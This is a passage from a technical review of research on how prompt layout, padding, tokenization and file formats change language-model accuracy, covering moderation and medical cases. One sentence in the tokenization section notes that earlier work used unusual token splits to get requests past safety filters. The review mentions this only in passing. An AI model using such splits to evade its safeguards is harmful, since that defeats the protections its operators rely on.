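Failing to find the evidence does not explain the losses either. When essays padded the prompt to about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy on the summing task fell by 59 points, but its success at reciting the problem word for word fell by only 8.

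The effects were much smaller in larger models. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0 to 7 points across the four tests, and Gemini 2.0's changed by between −3.9 and +6.2 points. The paper also reports a large drop in Claude's accuracy on MMLU, but it prints identical figures for Claude on two other tests, so its results for that model are unreliable. The newer models in Eliav's tests looked up facts almost perfectly in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, though looking up a fact is easier than adding numbers or writing a program.

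### Repeated filler and ordinary prose

Most developers add hundreds of words to a prompt. *VERIWORLD* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested padding of this size in a benchmark where models act in simulated 3D scenes. The model reads a list of objects with their positions, sizes, colours and shapes, and has to move the right one onto a platform. The researchers added 750 words to the end of the list, either as repeated filler or as coherent prose about something else. In a separate test of four models, they reordered the objects and their properties without changing any values.

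The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, out of 19 or 20 scenes per model.

| Model | Original list | Repeated filler | Unrelated prose | Reordered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 84 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55 | 65 | 55 | 85 |
| Six other models | 100 | 100 | 100 | not tested |

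Repeated filler made Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail in 13 of 20 scenes, all of which it had solved with the original list. Chance can't explain that, even allowing for the ten models tested. The added length and the reduction from eight rounds of actions to six can't explain it either, because prose padding with the same number of words and also six rounds did no harm. Zheng and colleagues do not explain why the repetition affected this model and no other.

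The result also shows that a poorly chosen control can mislead. If a researcher had used the repeated filler as a neutral baseline, the unrelated prose would have appeared to improve Sonnet's accuracy by 65 points.

Seven of the ten models solved every scene with the original list, so the task was too easy to reveal small losses in most of them. Qwen3-VL-30B had the most room to change in either direction, and it scored 55% with both the list and prose. However, a loss of a few points would not show up in 20 scenes.

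Reordering the list raised Qwen3-VL-30B's score from 11 successes to 17 and did not lower any other model's score. This gain of six scenes is suggestive but needs a larger test, as is true of Lin's gap of five or six messages between the schema and the system message.

### Irrelevant instructions of the same length

Coding agents often load "skills", which are files of instructions about a particular tool or kind of work. These stay in the prompt throughout a session, whether or not the current task needs them. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skills on 50 web development projects, each with 20 tasks. For each of 117 suitable pairs of skill and project, they compared using no skill, the suitable skill, and an unsuitable skill whose length was within 5% of the suitable one's.

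The table shows the differences in the percentage of tasks solved within two attempts, in points.

| Model | Suitable skill minus no skill | Unsuitable skill minus no skill | Suitable minus unsuitable skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Even suitable skills lowered every model's average score. For Sonnet and Qwen, an unsuitable skill did about as much harm as a suitable one, so Yang and Fan conclude that length caused most of the loss. They conclude that content caused most of it for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek.

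One of their examples shows how a skill's content can do harm. Sonnet gave a heading and a button the same label, which made an automatic test fail. Without a skill, it renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With the skill, which included an instruction to name buttons after what they do, it renamed the button "Create Blog Post". The new label still contained the words of the heading, so the test failed again.

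The control in this study, however, is an unsuitable skill rather than neutral filler, and its instructions can distract or mislead a model. The second column therefore measures the harm from adding any irrelevant skill, and some of the effect that Yang and Fan attribute to length could come from distraction. The result is still useful to developers, because a real prompt might include a forgotten skill.

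The split between the two pairs of models is also less certain than it looks. Sonnet's overall score without a skill varied by 4.4 points across three identical runs, which is more than the effect under study, and the losses for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are even smaller than that effect. The confidence intervals may miss some of this variation because they come from resampling pairs of skill and project.

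### Instructions that compete

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a prompt that stopped working as it grew. Jo asked Claude models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but models often answer "walk". In an earlier study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), adding a scaffold with instructions to state the situation, task, action and result raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 0% to 85%.

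On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a ten-line prompt with this scaffold succeeded in all 20 trials, and in all 100 when Jo repeated the test. Jo then put the same scaffold in a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. There it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it has reasoned. Some of the answers fit this explanation. In one, the model began by recommending walking, then worked through the scaffold and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second profile, the model recognized this in seven answers but recommended driving in only two of them. A schema that left no room for reasoning before the answer also lowered accuracy.

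But Jo did not test the long prompt without those instructions, or the short prompt with 50 lines of neutral text. The study therefore shows that the scaffold failed in this long prompt, but doesn't establish that complexity in general makes it fail. Jo also used only one question, so the 100 successful trials show that the model answers that question consistently but don't show whether the scaffold works on others. Both user profiles were detailed and appeared in the same long prompt, so the difference between their results suggests that content mattered.

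In a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, adding images to a prompt did no obvious harm, but a poor instruction about how to use them did. GPT-4o had to aim a projectile at a distant target, and it hit the target in 5 of 10 scenes when given only the coordinates. When it was also given images and told to estimate the direction by eye and then check it against the coordinates, it never hit the target. When the researchers kept the images but told it to use the coordinates, it hit the target in 6 of 10 scenes.

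In the shop's padded email prompt, the sentence about kettle colours is riskier than the one about the shop's branches because it is on the same topic as the customer's email, but neither is likely to make a strong current model choose the wrong label. A leftover instruction to open every reply with a one-line verdict would be a better candidate for deletion, because if the emails need any reasoning, it would make the model choose a label before comparing the delivery date with the policy.

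## Explanations of why layout matters

Causal attention partly explains why order matters, and rigid scoring makes some harmless changes look harmful. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for the remaining effects of layout. The best supported is underspecification, the idea that small features of layout can affect the answer more when the prompt leaves the task vague. Researchers have also run clean tests of tokenization, but most of the effects they found are small. The evidence for the other four is largely correlational. None of the six reliably predicts which of two layouts will work better with a new model.

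### Tokenization

Changing a space to a line break can change which tokens the model receives. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of "However", which is a single token together with the space before it. On a new line it becomes two tokens, one for the line break and one for the word without its space. The model therefore starts with a different representation of the same word in each layout.

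The size of the change depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) describes several ways tokenizers handle spaces. Some turn every tab, line break and run of spaces into one space, so a model that uses one of these would receive the shop's structured prompt without any line breaks. Others make each space a separate token or use single tokens for whole runs of spaces. The same edit can leave one model's input unchanged and add many tokens to another's, which may be one reason a format that works well for one model often works poorly for another.

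If tokenization matters, accuracy should sometimes change when the same text is split into different tokens. Researchers can test this because most strings can be split in many ways, although the tokenizer normally uses only one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the usual split with random alternatives and with a split into single characters. The string stays the same, so any difference in the output comes from the split.

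*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how the placement of a single space in tokens affects accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The space in "Answer: A" can be its own token or part of the letter's token. Joining it to the letter usually gave higher accuracy. Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points on five tests, but Qwen2.5-72B gained 11.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, so large models can evidently be affected too. A developer who leaves a space after "Answer:" may separate it from the letter and lower accuracy without noticing.

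Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways often does little harm to a model's understanding. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites earlier work that used such splits to get requests past safety filters. This worked because the splits preserved enough of the text's meaning for the models to understand it.

Other evidence is less direct. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote programs without changing what they do, for instance by renaming "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst", which Llama 3 splits into different tokens. Models were more sensitive to the rewrites that changed how a name was split, and the largest model in each series was usually less sensitive than the smaller ones. However, renaming also changes the text itself, so the different split may not be the only cause. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), adding up to two spaces at the start or end of a prompt produced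 very different documents, but not necessarily worse ones.

Tokenization explains how an edit that a reader would hardly notice can have an effect. But nearly every layout change alters some tokens, so tokenization does not explain why one edit lowers accuracy by 20 points and another does not lower it.

### Familiarity

A model may also do better with layouts that resemble its training text. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

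$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues first proposed that low-perplexity prompts work better. They tested two open model families, OPT and Bloom, on zero-shot prompts that worded the same task differently. On AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, OPT-175B scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across about 100 such prompts, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, meaning that prompts the model found more predictable tended to score higher.

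The relationship was weaker on other tasks. Of the 28 combinations of model and classification task, lower perplexity was associated with significantly higher accuracy in 16 and significantly lower accuracy in one. The other 11 showed no significant relationship. The prompts also differ in clarity as well as familiarity. Asking for "the most accurate label" specifies the kind of answer more clearly, and that alone could raise accuracy.

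A later study, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), looked for the effect inside the model. It changed the form of true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation. It then trained probes, small classifiers that try to tell from a model's internal representations whether a statement is true. On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. They did worse as the changes raised the statements' perplexity. The study trained new probes for each kind of change, so the decline did not come from using old probes on unfamiliar text.

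Two of Haller and colleagues' results do not fit the familiarity explanation, if perplexity is a good measure of familiarity. Translating the statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, but it made true statements harder to separate from false ones. Topics with low perplexity were also no more robust than others. Perplexity closely matched word counts in one model family's public training data, so a poor measure is probably not the whole reason for these results. However, Haller and colleagues changed the statements themselves and did not test headings, separators or the order of a prompt's parts.

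Comparisons of formats give mixed results. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models did best on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, when the prompt had the same format as in fine-tuning. On HumanEval a simpler prompt did better, and on two other tests the format hardly mattered. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that models did poorly on HellaSwag when they had to choose a letter instead of continuing the text, and suggests, as a hypothesis, that this is because training teaches models to continue text.

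### Distance between internal representations

Two prompts with the same meaning can have very different representations inside a model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue that this distance explains why the answers differ. Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the representations of the two prompts at some layer, and let $f(\mathbf{h})$ be the log-probability that the rest of the model gives to the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)$ measures how fast $f$ changes as each number in the representation changes. For a small difference $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

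$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0) \cdot \Delta\mathbf{h} = \|\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)\|\,\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the difference. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so

$$|f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_0)| \lesssim \|\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_0)\|\,\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|.$$

A high bound means that a model could be sensitive to layout, not that it is. Suppose the gradient has length 0.2 and the representations are 10 apart. The bound is then 2, so the probability of the correct answer could rise or fall by a factor of up to $e^2$, or about 7.4. But if the difference between the representations is at right angles to the gradient, the probability does not change.

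The bound is also approximate, because it ignores the higher-order terms of the expansion. An exact version would need the largest gradient on the straight line between the two representations. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. These could be large, since in Llama-3.2-3B the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

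They contrast this growth with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the classifier's representations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They cannot have done the same for the language models, where they report a distance of 70. If representations get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same.

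Liu and Chu compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often a model's correctness differs between two prompts. If a model answers a question correctly under 11 of 12 templates, its correctness differs in 11 of the 66 pairs of templates, and the question scores 0.17. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. But this is weak evidence, because the 11 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, came from four series with only two or three models each.

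While the model processed one prompt, Liu and Chu also replaced its representation at a chosen layer with the one from a second prompt of the same meaning. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three quarters of the way through. They conclude that distance between representations causes sensitivity. However, some reduction was almost guaranteed, because the model finished its computation with a representation taken from the other prompt. Replacing the representation at the last layer would reduce the difference to zero. The experiment shows that a prompt's effect passes through these representations, but it doesn't show that large distances cause more sensitivity than small ones.

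The distances give some idea of which edits disturb a model most. In most cases, typos moved the representation furthest, followed by changes to spacing, casing and punctuation, then by replaced words. Typos were also among the most harmful edits in *Brittlebench*. The results for word order are unclear, because reordering templates moved the representation further than replacing words according to the main text, but less far according to the appendix.

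Liu and Chu also found that the template usually influenced the model's raw score for the correct letter more than the question did. Some of their templates end with "Answer:" or an instruction to reply with a letter, and others stop after the last option. The clearer endings could raise the scores of all four letters together without changing which one is highest, so the model's answer would stay the same.

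### Unstable combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how words combine to produce an answer. They mask some of the words in a question and record $v$, the log-odds of the correct answer given the words that remain. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is the part of the score that appears only when both are present:

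$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

In the shop's email, "not" and "used" mean something together that neither means alone. Suppose $v$ is 1.0 with both words, 0.2 with only "not", −0.3 with only "used" and 0.1 with neither. The interaction is $1.0 - 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2$. For any set of words $S$, the general formula is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|}\, v(S').$$

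The researchers calculate the interactions for one question in two layouts. If a strong interaction is $I$ in one layout and $I'$ in the other, its instability is

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(|I| + |I'|)},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign reverses. Their sensitivity measure averages this over strong interactions, questions and pairs of layouts. One of their examples asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61. The one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, so its instability was 2.

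Qin and colleagues applied the measure to 50 open models, using five templates that differed only in details such as casing and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Even when a model gave the same answer in both layouts, most of its strong interactions reversed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. Models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers.

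Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- instruction tuning
- a larger model
- a dense architecture, in which the whole network processes every token, instead of a mixture of experts, in which only selected parts do
- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit usually coming from the first one

Mixture-of-experts models remained more sensitive to layout when the researchers compared models that used similar numbers of parameters per token. The researchers suggest that changing the layout can send the same text through different parts of the network. The findings about the four factors also held for open-ended tasks and for reworded or reordered prompts.

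All four mainly made interactions between a few words more stable. Interactions between many words were the least stable, and their stability changed little. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that complex patterns are hard for models to learn in a stable way, but the way interactions are calculated may also contribute. Calculating an interaction between $k$ words involves adding and subtracting $2^k$ scores. If a new layout shifts each score independently by about $\sigma$, the interaction shifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{2^k}$, which is $2\sigma$ for two words and $32\sigma$ for ten.

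The interactions are also defined to add up to the model's score, so they describe its output in more detail but do not identify a separate cause. Qin and colleagues did not change an interaction to see whether the answer became more stable. Their evidence for the effect of worked examples is stronger, because they compared the same models with and without the examples.

### How answers take shape across layers

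In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network an answer forms. They recorded the representation of the last prompt token for thousands of multiple-choice questions and measured isotropy, which is how evenly the representations spread out in all directions. In five open models, isotropy rose through the early layers and then typically dropped sharply between two neighbouring layers, a drop the researchers call an isotropy cliff. At the same point, the representations of questions with the same correct letter began to cluster.

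Steeper cliffs went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in isotropy and accuracy. This figure combines easy and hard tests, so it partly reflects their difficulty. A comparison of layouts on a single test is more useful here. The researchers wrote each question in four layouts:

- a block with labels such as "Question:" and "Choices:" on separate lines
- a compact block with fewer line breaks
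- a single run of prose
- a delimited version with capitals, double bars and semicolons

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on OpenBookQA in per cent, with the change in isotropy in brackets. A negative number is a cliff.

| Model | Block | Compact block | Prose | Delimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.3 (−0.26) | 78.5 (−0.08) | 60.5 (+0.05) | 43.8 (+0.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 (−0.25) | 65.1 (−0.54) | 37.1 (0.00) | 52.2 (−0.03) |
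| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 (−0.21) | 73.8 (−0.41) | 58.6 (+0.06) | 63.9 (0.00) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 (−0.08) | 69.9 (−0.08) | 52.3 (−0.02) | 60.1 (−0.02) |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 (−0.58) | 83.8 (−0.55) | 81.6 (−0.34) | 80.1 (−0.53) |

The two blocks gave higher accuracy than the other layouts on every model, and in most models they also had the steepest cliffs. However, Qwen2.5-3B was most accurate with the compact block but had a steeper cliff with the ordinary block.

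Coskun and colleagues tested whether the cliff matters by removing, just after it, the ten directions in which the representations varied most. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 41.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and by 15 to 34 points for three other models. It fell only 3 points for Qwen3-8B, because that model's clusters formed again a few layers later. The same operation one to three layers earlier reduced accuracy by at most 7 points.

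The models need something in those directions to answer. But the operation removed much of the information in that layer, including whatever separated the answers, so the loss may have little to do with isotropy itself. The researchers also did not try to restore the cliff in a layout that lacked one, which would better test whether layout affects accuracy through the cliff.

### Prompts that leave the task vague

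In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from prompts that don't name the task, such as a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:". They tested ten of these minimal prompts on each of three tasks, along with ten instruction prompts that stated the task and listed the allowed labels. They took or adapted prompts from earlier studies and had GPT-4o write more where they found too few. The models were three sizes of Llama, with and without instruction tuning.

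The clearest gain was on MMLU. Under log-likelihood scoring, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.2% with minimal prompts, and the standard deviation between prompts was 20.7 points. Instruction prompts raised the average to 68.9% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.7. Adding two worked examples per class to the minimal prompts helped nearly as much, with an average of 66.7% and a standard deviation of 2.4.

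Label probabilities help to explain why layout matters. With minimal prompts on AG News, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B gave each topic label an average probability of 0.025% or less, so a small change to the prompt could easily change how the labels ranked. With instruction prompts, each label received between 3% and 11%. Prompts that gave the labels more probability were also more accurate.

AG News is also the main counterexample to the idea that clearer instructions help, because instruction prompts lowered the untuned Llama-2-13B's accuracy on it from 60.5% to 49.4%.

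Pecher and colleagues also trained probes to predict the correct label from each layer. In the middle layers, the probes usually did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with instruction prompts, and accuracy fell towards the end of the network. The researchers conclude that the models could often solve the task but failed to express the answer. Haller and colleagues, by contrast, found damage to the representations. The two findings are compatible because Haller and colleagues altered the statement to be judged, while Pecher and colleagues left the text intact and altered the request around it. Most layout changes are more like those Pecher and colleagues made, which gives some reason to expect that the information survives in the representations.

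A task description and a list of labels add content to a prompt, so these experiments do not test layout alone. Pecher and colleagues also count Sclar and colleagues' study among those with underspecified prompts, although its prompts had a written instruction and at least one solved example. Underspecified prompts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the gaps found in 2023.

Çelebi and Penczynski ran the most relevant test for layout. They found that formatting made a difference much less often when the prompt contained the full codebook.

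Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found a similar benefit from specific wording. They rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 100. Scores varied less when instructions used technical terms and explicit directions, such as "Validate function parameters" rather than "Check the inputs". A program that added such wording reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. However, specific wording also changes what the prompt asks for, because a vague request has more than one acceptable answer.

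They also describe a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average scores show less variation in score between versions. Part of that relationship is unavoidable because scores can't exceed 100, so an instruction can average close to 100 only if nearly all its versions score close to 100.

### One case compared

Qwen2.5-3B's results on OpenBookQA differ by 34.7 points between the compact block and the delimited layout. Both layouts present the parts in the same order, so an explanation based on causal attention does not predict this gap. With four worked examples in the prompt, the spread across the four layouts falls to 4.5 points. The larger and newer Qwen3-8B has a spread of only 3.7 points without any examples.

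| Explanation | Prediction for this case | Fit | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | New separators can change accuracy | Does not predict which layout wins | Intervention: same text, different split |
| Familiarity | The unusual delimited layout does worst | Right for both Qwen models, but the Llama models and Mistral did worst with prose | Mostly correlation with perplexity, plus some changes of format |
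| Internal distance | A large gap is possible | Does not predict which layout wins | Correlation, plus an intervention with a nearly guaranteed result |
| Unstable combinations | Examples and larger models shrink the gap | Good | Correlation for the interactions, direct comparison for the examples |
| Isotropy cliff | The layout with the steepest cliff does best | Partial | Correlation for layout, intervention for accuracy in general |
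| Underspecification | Making the task clearer shrinks the gap | Good | Intervention, but one that also adds content |

Underspecification probably explains the most. None of the four layouts tells the model to reply with a letter, and the worked examples show that a letter is the expected answer. But the layouts are about equally underspecified, so this explains why the gap can be so large, but not why the delimited version came last.

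Log-likelihood scoring may account for some of the rest. In the delimited layout, where an option looks like "A=water and sunlight", the model may have been about to write the answer's words instead of its letter. Having the model write out its answers would show how much of the 34.7 points is a loss of accuracy that a user would notice.

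## Layout effects in working systems and ways to reduce them

In a working system, software may have to extract text from a file before the model reads it, and a wrong answer can affect a customer or a patient. The largest layout effects occur in such systems. In one document service, changing only the file format lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points. In content moderation, two versions of the same rules had almost identical accuracy but led to different decisions on individual cases. Developers can reduce these effects, but the remedies that work best in small open models are often unavailable or unnecessary in the strongest commercial ones.

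### The same document in four file formats

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, uploaded the same records to four commercial services as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (comma-separated values). The services were OpenAI's with GPT-4o, Anthropic's with Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's with Qwen-Long. Each service converts uploaded files into text for the model in its own way.

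The researchers took 250 cases from each of four datasets: US medical exam questions, health records they assembled themselves, a test for discrimination in decisions about people, and credit card accounts whose holders might default. The instructions stayed the same, and each service processed each file three times at temperature zero, for a total of 48,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the four formats did not all lead to the same decision.

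| Dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 65.9 | 76.4 | 17.4 | 42.0 |
| Health records | 29.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 57.2 |
| Discrimination test | 17.1 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 21.7 |
| Credit cards | 52.9 | 25.5 | 91.6 | 77.1 |

The average is 41.3%, but some of these flips are run-to-run noise. With CSV health records, OpenAI's service reached the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of cases, compared with more than 95% for each of the other formats. The CSV format clearly made decisions erratic rather than pushing them steadily towards another answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often decisions would differ if the same file were submitted four times, so there is no baseline for the 41.3%.

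The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. The next table shows how many points accuracy changed from plain text on the two datasets where it was measured.

| Format and dataset | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown, medical exam | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| JSON, medical exam | +0.3 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −16.6 |
| CSV, medical exam | −52.3 | −25.2 | −1.2 | +1.6 |
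| Markdown, health records | 0.0 | −3.1 | +5.0 | −3.3 |
| JSON, health records | −7.9 | +6.9 | −5.0 | −1.2 |
| CSV, health records | −28.8 | −11.6 | −3.8 | −56.0 |

The abstract gives the largest drop as 53.63%, but the results show 56.00 points. Most of the big losses came from CSV. JSON also labels every field and usually did little harm, so the losses do not reflect a general weakness with structured data. The effect of CSV also varied. Alibaba's service lost 56 points with CSV health records but gained slightly with CSV exam questions, and Google's lost less than 4 points with either.

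### What reached the model

Two experts compared the four files for each of 20 randomly chosen cases and found that the content was the same. They did not check the text that each service extracted from the files, so the study cannot show whether conversion altered what the models received. If a service cut a long cell short or separated values from their column names, accuracy would fall even if the model could read tables well.

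Faulty text extraction could explain the results at least as well as difficulty reading tables. The same CSV file greatly reduced accuracy in one service and barely affected it in another. When Eliav put tables directly into the prompt, other models looked up facts in them almost perfectly in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also blame the services' document processing, but leave separating the effects of extracting, splitting and formatting the text to future work. Developers can remove most of the uncertainty by extracting the text in their own software and putting it in the prompt.

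The services also had to list up to ten facts from the file in support of each decision. The researchers sorted these facts into categories such as age or symptom and compared the categories cited in different formats. For two sets of categories $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the answer from plain text cites age, symptom and test result, and the answer from CSV cites age and job, they share one category out of four, an overlap of 0.25. An overlap below 0.3 counted as evidence drift, which occurred in 25.1% of cases on average. The decision also changed in 63.6% of the cases with drift. It stayed the same in the other 36.4%, or about 9% of all cases.

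In one example, Google's service assessed a 50-year-old married man who had made one late payment in six months. It predicted a default from the Markdown file, citing the late payment and the balance owed, but predicted no default from the JSON file, citing his age, sex and marital status. This is worrying in a credit decision, whichever prediction is right. But the cited facts are not a record of how the model reached its answer, and they may also vary between runs on the same file.

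### Converting files and repeating runs

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the exam questions and health records. In the first, voting, they ran each file three times in its original format and took the majority decision. This lowered the share of cases with conflicting decisions by only 7.1 percentage points on average, and raised it by 4.3 points for Alibaba's service on the exam questions. Voting can remove random errors, but not errors that the format causes in every run.

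The second remedy, format routing, converts each incoming file to the format that had worked best for that service and type of task. It lowered the share of conflicting decisions by 44.2 percentage points, removing nearly all of the conflicts. But this result was almost certain in advance, because converting every file to the same format, even the worst one, leaves no differences in format to cause conflicts.

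The gain in accuracy is better evidence that routing helps. OpenAI's service got 69.9% of the health records right as CSV files and 98.7% after conversion to Markdown, a gain of 28.7 points (95% confidence interval 22 to 36). The conversion takes very little computing, since ordinary software can do it without calling a model. The gain applies only to files that would otherwise arrive in a bad format. Converting the same records from plain text to Markdown made no difference to accuracy.

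### Moderation rules as prompts

Some online platforms now put their content rules in a prompt and have a model apply them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach at Spotify on 2,115 requests that users had typed to generate playlists. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as a violation of one rule, such as the rule on hate or the rule on self-harm. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the requests, and constrained decoding limited its answers to the allowed labels, so unreadable answers cannot explain any differences between prompts. The prompts were for research, and Spotify does not use them in production.

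The researchers compared the original rules with five other versions, running each version five times. The structured version, with bullets and sections, was the most accurate, and the verbose version was the least accurate. But these versions also change the wording, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of layout. For example, the structured rule on hate adds that such requests "are prohibited", and the verbose rule replaces short phrases with long ones.

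The version with altered punctuation, which comes closest to a pure change of layout, scored 78.90%. A version with shortened text scored 78.97%, a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers separately compared rules written in plain text, XML, YAML and JSON. They report that accuracy differed but show the results only in a chart, without giving the values.

Although the punctuated and shortened versions had nearly the same overall accuracy, they labelled some requests differently. Palla and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity. They do not count the requests affected, and the number cannot be worked out from accuracy alone. Each version was wrong on about 21% of requests, so the share that only one version labelled correctly could be anywhere from almost none, if the errors fell on the same requests, to about 42%, if they never overlapped.

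When a post is judged this way, the outcome could depend on whether a developer had shortened a sentence or moved some commas in the prompt. The platform would have no reason to notice, because its overall accuracy would be the same either way. There may still be a right answer for that post, but overall accuracy cannot show which version of the prompt gives it. A platform could run disputed posts through several equally accurate versions and send any that get different results to a human moderator. Palla and colleagues recommend testing for such disagreements and recording every edit to a prompt and the reason for it. With that record, the platform could at least tell which version judged a post.

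Results were similar for other models. The version of the rules had less effect on larger models, but it still mattered. Even with a highly capable model, accuracy on hate was about 5 points higher with a version written for human annotators than with the structured one, though overall accuracy was almost equal. A structured version is therefore not the best choice for every rule. Adding detail to the rules raised average accuracy, as a full codebook did in Çelebi and Penczynski's strategic tasks.

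### Spaces and capitals in medical messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined whether harmless changes to patients' messages altered the advice that models gave. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. They recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a resource such as a lab test.

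They made nine kinds of change, including extra spaces, all lower case and all capitals, which leave the words unchanged. A model can give different advice in response to the same message, so they also resampled the replies to the unedited messages and subtracted that variation. The comparison of file formats lacked this control.

The first three columns of numbers in the table show the increase, in points, in advice to manage at home compared with repeated runs of the original. The last column shows the change in accuracy in conversations with several turns, from a separate test in which the models diagnosed 1,333 cases.

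| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | −9.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | −8.0 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 | −6.5 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | not tested |

Extra spaces therefore changed the advice on self-care in about 6 more cases per 100 than would have changed by chance. The effect on the other two questions was small, at 0.9 points for seeing a clinician and a non-significant 0.3 points for tests and other resources. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

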